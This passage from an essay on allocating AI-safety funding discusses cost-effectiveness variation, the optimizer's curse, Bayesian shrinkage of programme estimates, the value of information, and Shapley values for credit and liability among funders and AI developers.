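Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. They adjusted the estimates where possible to make them comparable, and expressed each as the net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, others cost more than $10 billion per life-year, and the median was $42,000.

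The table adds what $10M would buy at the median cost for each type of measure.

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year | Life-years saved by $10M |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 | 526 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 | 208 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 | 4 |

The median for controlling toxins is about 147 times the median for medicine. In the three-cause model of AI risk, the largest removal effect is only 2.5 times the smallest. If the cost-effectiveness of AI programmes varied even a tenth as much as that of these American measures, this variation could easily outweigh the differences in size between causes.

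Tengs then worked with John Graham and a team at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis to estimate what better choices could achieve. They found annual costs and effects for 185 measures and asked experts how widely each was already used. According to Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, 638,000 more, and lowered the average cost of each year saved from about $36,000 to about $17,000.

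No single decision-maker could have made this change. Much of the cost of controlling toxins falls on companies, and if the EPA excused a factory from installing a filter, the factory would not spend the savings on vaccines. The calculation also counts only years of life. Controlling toxins can prevent nonfatal illnesses and can protect wildlife, which the Science Advisory Board wanted the EPA to treat as no less important than human health.

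People also drew conclusions that the data do not support. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, criticised how people used the 1995 study in American arguments about regulation. Economists often analyse proposals that are never adopted, and even in the later study, some of the 185 measures were not in use. The median of $2.8M per life-year saved by regulating toxins may therefore partly reflect expensive proposals that the government had sensibly rejected, so it does not measure what Americans were paying.

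### What carries over to AI

The EPA's rankings resemble the surveys of AI risk. Morgenstern describes the rankings as expert opinion and says the project involved more judgement than its organisers had planned. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but had to guess whether the hundreds or thousands of others were worse, or whether the agency had studied the worst ones first. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no comparable data, since no such catastrophe has happened.

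The warning about low rankings also applies to AI safety. Suppose experts put the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack at 1%, partly because they expect companies that sell DNA to keep screening their orders. A funder who saw the low figure and stopped supporting screening might raise the risk.

Researchers cannot yet produce a table like that of Tengs and colleagues for AI. Doctors can compare the number of deaths among patients who received a treatment with the number among patients who did not. An AI safety researcher can count how many dangerous requests a safeguard blocks, but has to guess how many catastrophes that prevents. If a funder estimated the cost of removing one point of risk for 50 AI programmes and found that the highest was 147 times the lowest, much of the difference might be due to errors in these guesses. Moving money to the programmes that looked cheapest would then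 achieve less than estimated, because programmes with overoptimistic estimates would be more likely to look cheap.

Better data did not remove this problem from environmental policy either. Hammitt notes that no practical experiment can measure the cancer risk from very low doses of some chemicals, so estimates of the cost per life saved by controlling them depend on extrapolation. Whether an analyst calls such a chemical hazardous can depend on whether they presume it is safe or hazardous until the evidence shows otherwise. AI funders face the same choice of starting assumption about programmes. A funder that requires direct evidence that a programme lowers the risk of catastrophe will reject nearly all of them, including any that would have worked.

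## When shares should guide effort

If nobody can measure how much an AI programme lowers the risk of catastrophe, the funder may wonder why its estimates for the three programmes should count for more than the adviser's shares. The estimates (3% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C) are guesses, and the people who supplied them may want the grants. The shares are also guesses, but experts have at least debated them in public.

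### When the funder barely knows what programmes achieve

The programme with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, because overestimated programmes are more likely to come top. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, which the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

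Choosing the option with the highest estimated benefit favours the options we know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charity programmes, half well studied and half speculative. The two halves were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the well-studied programme with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the programme with the highest estimate overall.

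The usual remedy is to start with a prior guess, made before looking at the estimate, and move only part of the way towards the estimate. If errors and true effects both follow a bell curve, the weight to put on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²)

where "spread" means standard deviation, and the prior gets the rest of the weight. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post by a charity evaluator, illustrates the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them scored 4.88.

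Suppose the funder's prior guess is that any programme removes 1% of the risk it acts on. Programmes probably differ by multiples, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the guess and the estimate. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two percentages and taking the square root. B's 40% becomes 6.3%, which is 0.25 of the 4 points that need misuse. C's 10% becomes 3.2%, or 0.25 of 8 points, and A's 3% becomes 1.7%, or 0.17 of 10 points. B's lead over A falls from 5.3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. (These are the funder's original estimates, before the expert survey led it to cut B to about 0.7 points.)

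| Spread of errors, compared with real differences between programmes | Weight on the estimate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Half as large | 80% | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Twice as large | 20% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Three times as large | 10% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Estimates worthless | 0% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

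In the last two rows, the programmes rank in the same order as the adviser's shares of their causes. The correction would not change the order if the programmes initially had the same expected effect, as titotal's did. But a 1% cut removes more risk when the risk is larger, so the size of the cause matters more the less the funder trusts the estimates. Spending in proportion to size also assumes that nobody knows which cause is more tractable.

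A overtakes B once the errors in the estimates are about a third larger than the real differences between programmes, and errors that large are quite plausible for AI. But if the funder trusts B's estimate more than A's, and gives them weights of 80% and 20%, B leads by 6 to 1, more than before the correction.

The last row ranks programmes by the removal effects of their causes, not by Shapley share. The two rankings are the same in this model but differ in the example of the two reckless developers. In that example, a funder who knew nothing about any programme should work on misuse before trying to persuade a single developer, even though misuse has the smaller share.

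The prior can also differ between programmes. The funder knows what each programme costs, and it should expect more from $80M than from $10M. Suppose its prior is 1% for every $10M spent, and it again gives prior and estimate equal weight. C then removes 0.18 points per $10M, A 0.17 and B 0.09. With a prior of 1% for every programme, A would have been clearly ahead. If the funder also takes into account that typical alignment work removes only about 0.03 points per $10M, A falls to just under 0.1.

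GiveWell admits that priors are hard to justify. The prior for a deworming charity could come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from all charities, and nobody has the figures for any of these. GiveWell recalls that when BeerAdvocate reduced the number of imaginary reviews, lesser-known beers displaced the mainstream ones at the top of its list. According to titotal, the correction also requires two spreads that nobody can observe directly, so a bad correction could make matters worse. I would worry more if the alternative were a good measurement, but giving the estimates full weight means choosing a worse prior.

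### Choosing where to look for programmes

If the largest cause of risk has no good programme to fund, a funder can pay people to look for one. The size of a cause is a better guide to where to look for programmes than to which programmes to fund. The encyclopedia entry *Value of information* explains that information is worth more when it is more likely to change a decision and when that change would bring a larger improvement.

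Suppose the funder has $20M to spend, and the best option it knows is C, which removes 0.8 points. It could first pay researchers another $1M to look for something better. Whichever cause they study, they have a 10% chance of finding a $20M programme that removes 20% of the risk that depends on that cause.

| Cause to search | Effect of the programme they might find | Improvement on C | Value of the search |
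|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |
| Racing | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| Misuse | 0.8 points | None | None |

At C's rate, $1M removes 0.04 points. A discovery is useful only if it beats that rate, and one about misuse would only equal it. Searching is therefore worthwhile for misalignment and racing but not for misuse, even though a discovery about misalignment would remove only 2.5 times as much risk as one about misuse.

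This assumes that the researchers are equally likely to succeed everywhere. If many people have already looked for alignment programmes and the chance of finding a new one is below about 3%, the search is not worth doing.

*Prioritization when size matters* recommends ranking opportunities by the value one expects them to have after further analysis. It gives the example of climate change, which looked unattractive to many donors because it already received so much money. The post concludes that people were right to look for opportunities there anyway, because the topic is so large and varied that some good ones were likely to turn up. Research can also do better than existing programmes. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* describes rough estimates by Max Dalton suggesting that carefully chosen research on neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best direct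 health programmes.

Uncertainty can make a programme worth testing even if its expected direct benefits don't justify its cost. Askell (2019) argues in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* that if two programmes have the same expected value, we should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because we will learn more from funding it. Askell also notes that a sceptical prior may keep the expected values from being equal.

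Programme A shows how a test could help. Suppose again that it has a 10% chance of removing 3 points and otherwise removes nothing. Funding it without a test is worse value than funding C, which removes 0.4 points per $10M. If a $1M pilot would reveal whether the method works, there is a 10% chance that the funder would switch from an option worth 0.4 points to one worth 3. The pilot is therefore worth 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26 points, more than six times what $1M buys at C's rate. This holds only if the result could change the funder's decision. The pilot is worth nothing if the method would pass on today's models whether or not it works on more capable ones.

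Field-building is a slower way to search for approaches that work. Funders pay for courses, fellowships and first jobs before anyone knows which programmes the new people will run. Because these people can change approaches as they learn what works, funders don't need an estimate for each approach, and the size of the whole cause is a sensible starting point.

Field-building helps most when a field is young. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems of unknown difficulty with giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but has a cost we could estimate fairly well. Suppose a problem might take anything from $1M to about $1B to solve, and the cost is equally likely to fall in each of the ten doublings in that range. If the first $1M has failed, the next $1M has a 10% chance of solving the problem, but if $500M has failed, the chance is only about 0.3%. A cause with a large share of the risk and many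 researchers may therefore be a worse place for field-building than a smaller one with hardly any. New researchers also take years to train, so they can do little about risks that arrive before they finish.

### Funders who share a project

Funders who work together often want to know how much credit each deserves. If four funders each put $5M into C, each has a Shapley value of 0.2 points, a quarter of the risk C removes. That quarter is a share among agents, so it is unrelated to racing's 29%, which is a share among causes.

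In *Shapley values*, Sempere argues that funders should choose projects by their own Shapley value instead of by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with them and without them. For example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either pay for one project together, worth 15 units of good, or each pay for a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each would have a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. If both try to maximize counterfactual impact, they may choose the joint project and do 15 units of good instead of 20. Their Shapley values split the credit for the joint project equally, giving each of them 7.5, compared with 10 for a separate project, so choosing by Shapley value favors the separate projects.

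The loss can be larger when more people are involved. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100 units of good, which needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Each person's counterfactual impact is higher on the joint project, because it would fail without them, but they would do 200 units of good in total by working separately.

But when Alice compares 15 with 10, she assumes that Bob will do whatever she does. She controls only her own money, so she should compare the totals separately for each choice Bob might make.

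| | Bob pays for the joint project | Bob pays for his own project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice pays for her own project | 10 | 20 |

If Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice should complete it, even though her Shapley value would be only 7.5. If she doesn't know whether he will pay, she should join only if she thinks the chance that he will is above two thirds. If they can talk, they should agree on separate projects, which are worth 20 in total, rather than the joint project, which is worth 15. They don't need to divide the credit to make that comparison.

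*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* supports Sempere's view with an example in which three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their counterfactual impacts add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine. Yet the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If each team considered only its own 12.5%, all three might give up on work that is well worth doing.

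A commenter replied that the 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out, the figure rises, reaching 50% for a team working alone. The commenter also gave a case in which Shapley values lead to a worse result. A vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net benefit is 2 with one or two teams, but only 1 with three. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of one third. If every team joins because its value is positive, all three go ahead, although the expected net benefit would be higher if one stayed out.

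Another commenter objected that teams should compare their Shapley value per dollar with other uses of the money, not with zero. That comparison might keep some teams out, but they couldn't use it to decide which one should go. The post's author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but complained that the advice to "just model counterfactuals better" gives no guidance on how to cooperate. The complaint is fair, because large funders deal with each other for years, and one that always waits for others to pay may teach them to wait too. The funder should count this among the effects of its behaviour.

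### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued against choosing by one's share of a joint result, which he called the "Share-of-the-Total View". In his first case, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. I am one of five people available, and I could instead save ten other people elsewhere on my own. If all five of us go to the miners, my share is 100 / 5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view I should join them. But the other four would have saved the miners without me, so if I join them, ten people die needlessly.

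In the second case, only four people are available, all four are needed, and I could save fifty people elsewhere. My share of the hundred is only 25, so on this view I should leave. A hundred people then die instead of fifty. Parfit concludes that I should do whatever leads to the most lives saved, however many other people help.

*Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) applies Shapley values to Parfit's cases. These values give the right answers if the calculation includes what I could do elsewhere. In the first case, my Shapley value is 28 if I leave and 26 if I stay. In the second, it is 62.5 if I stay and 50 if I leave. In each case, the gap equals the difference in total lives saved divided by the number of people: 10 / 5 = 2 and 50 / 4 = 12.5. Someone who can do this calculation already knows the totals and could compare them directly.

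Shapley values also depend on how the contributors are divided into agents. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60M to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten organisations that are all necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in both versions, so a donor deciding whether to fund them should use that figure.

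### Dividing responsibility and costs

People sometimes need shares that add up to 100%. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

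Philosophers have disputed this answer. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston objects that the answer commits Parfit to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which is hard to reconcile with rejecting the Share-of-the-Total View. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his claim that we sometimes need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Even without that appeal, each shooter could be to blame for taking a risk, since neither could be sure that the other would hit.

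Courts have to divide damages even when philosophers disagree about how to do it. Suppose two AI developers release equally dangerous systems, and the result is $10B of damage that either system would have caused alone. If each developer owes only for damage that would not have happened without its system, the victims get nothing. If the damage required both systems, the same rule makes each developer owe the full $10B, for a total of $20B. Shapley values assign $5B to each developer in both cases, so the victims receive what they lost.

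These payments also affect how careful developers are. Suppose either system is enough to cause the damage, and each developer could make its own system safe for $3B. Under the rule based on what each developer changed, both might release dangerous systems, because neither owes anything as long as the other's system is also dangerous. With Shapley shares, each would rather spend $3B on safety than pay $5B in damages. If only one makes its system safe, the other would owe the whole $10B, so it has even more reason to make its own safe.

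Shares work less well when damage occurs only if both systems contribute to it. If either developer could prevent $10B of damage by spending $6B, each would rather pay its $5B share. Making each developer liable for the full $10B would fix the incentive, but together they would pay $20B if neither acted. A government might therefore use shares to compensate victims and a separate fine to deter developers.

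Shares are also useful for dividing contributions to a common fund. Suppose three developers need secure testing facilities, which would cost $10M, $20M and $40M if each built its own. The $40M facility would serve all three. If each paid only what it would add to the cost by joining last, the developer that needs the largest facility would pay $20M and the others nothing, leaving half the cost unpaid. Under Shapley values, all three split the first $10M equally, the two that need larger facilities split the next $10M equally, and the one that needs the largest pays the remaining $20M.

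| Developer | Cost of building alone | Shapley share of the joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $10M | $3.3M |
| Medium | $20M | $8.3M |
| Large | $40M | $28.3M |

The shares cover the whole cost, and each developer pays less than it would alone, so all three have a reason to join. Rothman and Greenland's objection that there is no reasonable way to divide causation matters less here because the developers only need a rule they can accept.

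The same fund would still have to decide how to spend its money based on what each option would achieve. Developers whose systems account for half of the risk might reasonably provide half of the money, but the best use of it could be DNA screening.

Shapley shares also leave out factors courts usually consider. A developer that ignored repeated warnings gets the same share as one that took every reasonable precaution, if their systems did the same damage. Developers could also try to manipulate the list of parties. In the case where either system was enough to cause $10B of damage, suppose one developer splits its work between two subsidiaries, and its system needs both. Each subsidiary's Shapley value is $1.7B, so that developer's bill falls from $5B to $3.3B and its rival's rises to $6.7B. A liability law based on shares would have to treat companies under common ownership as a single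 party.
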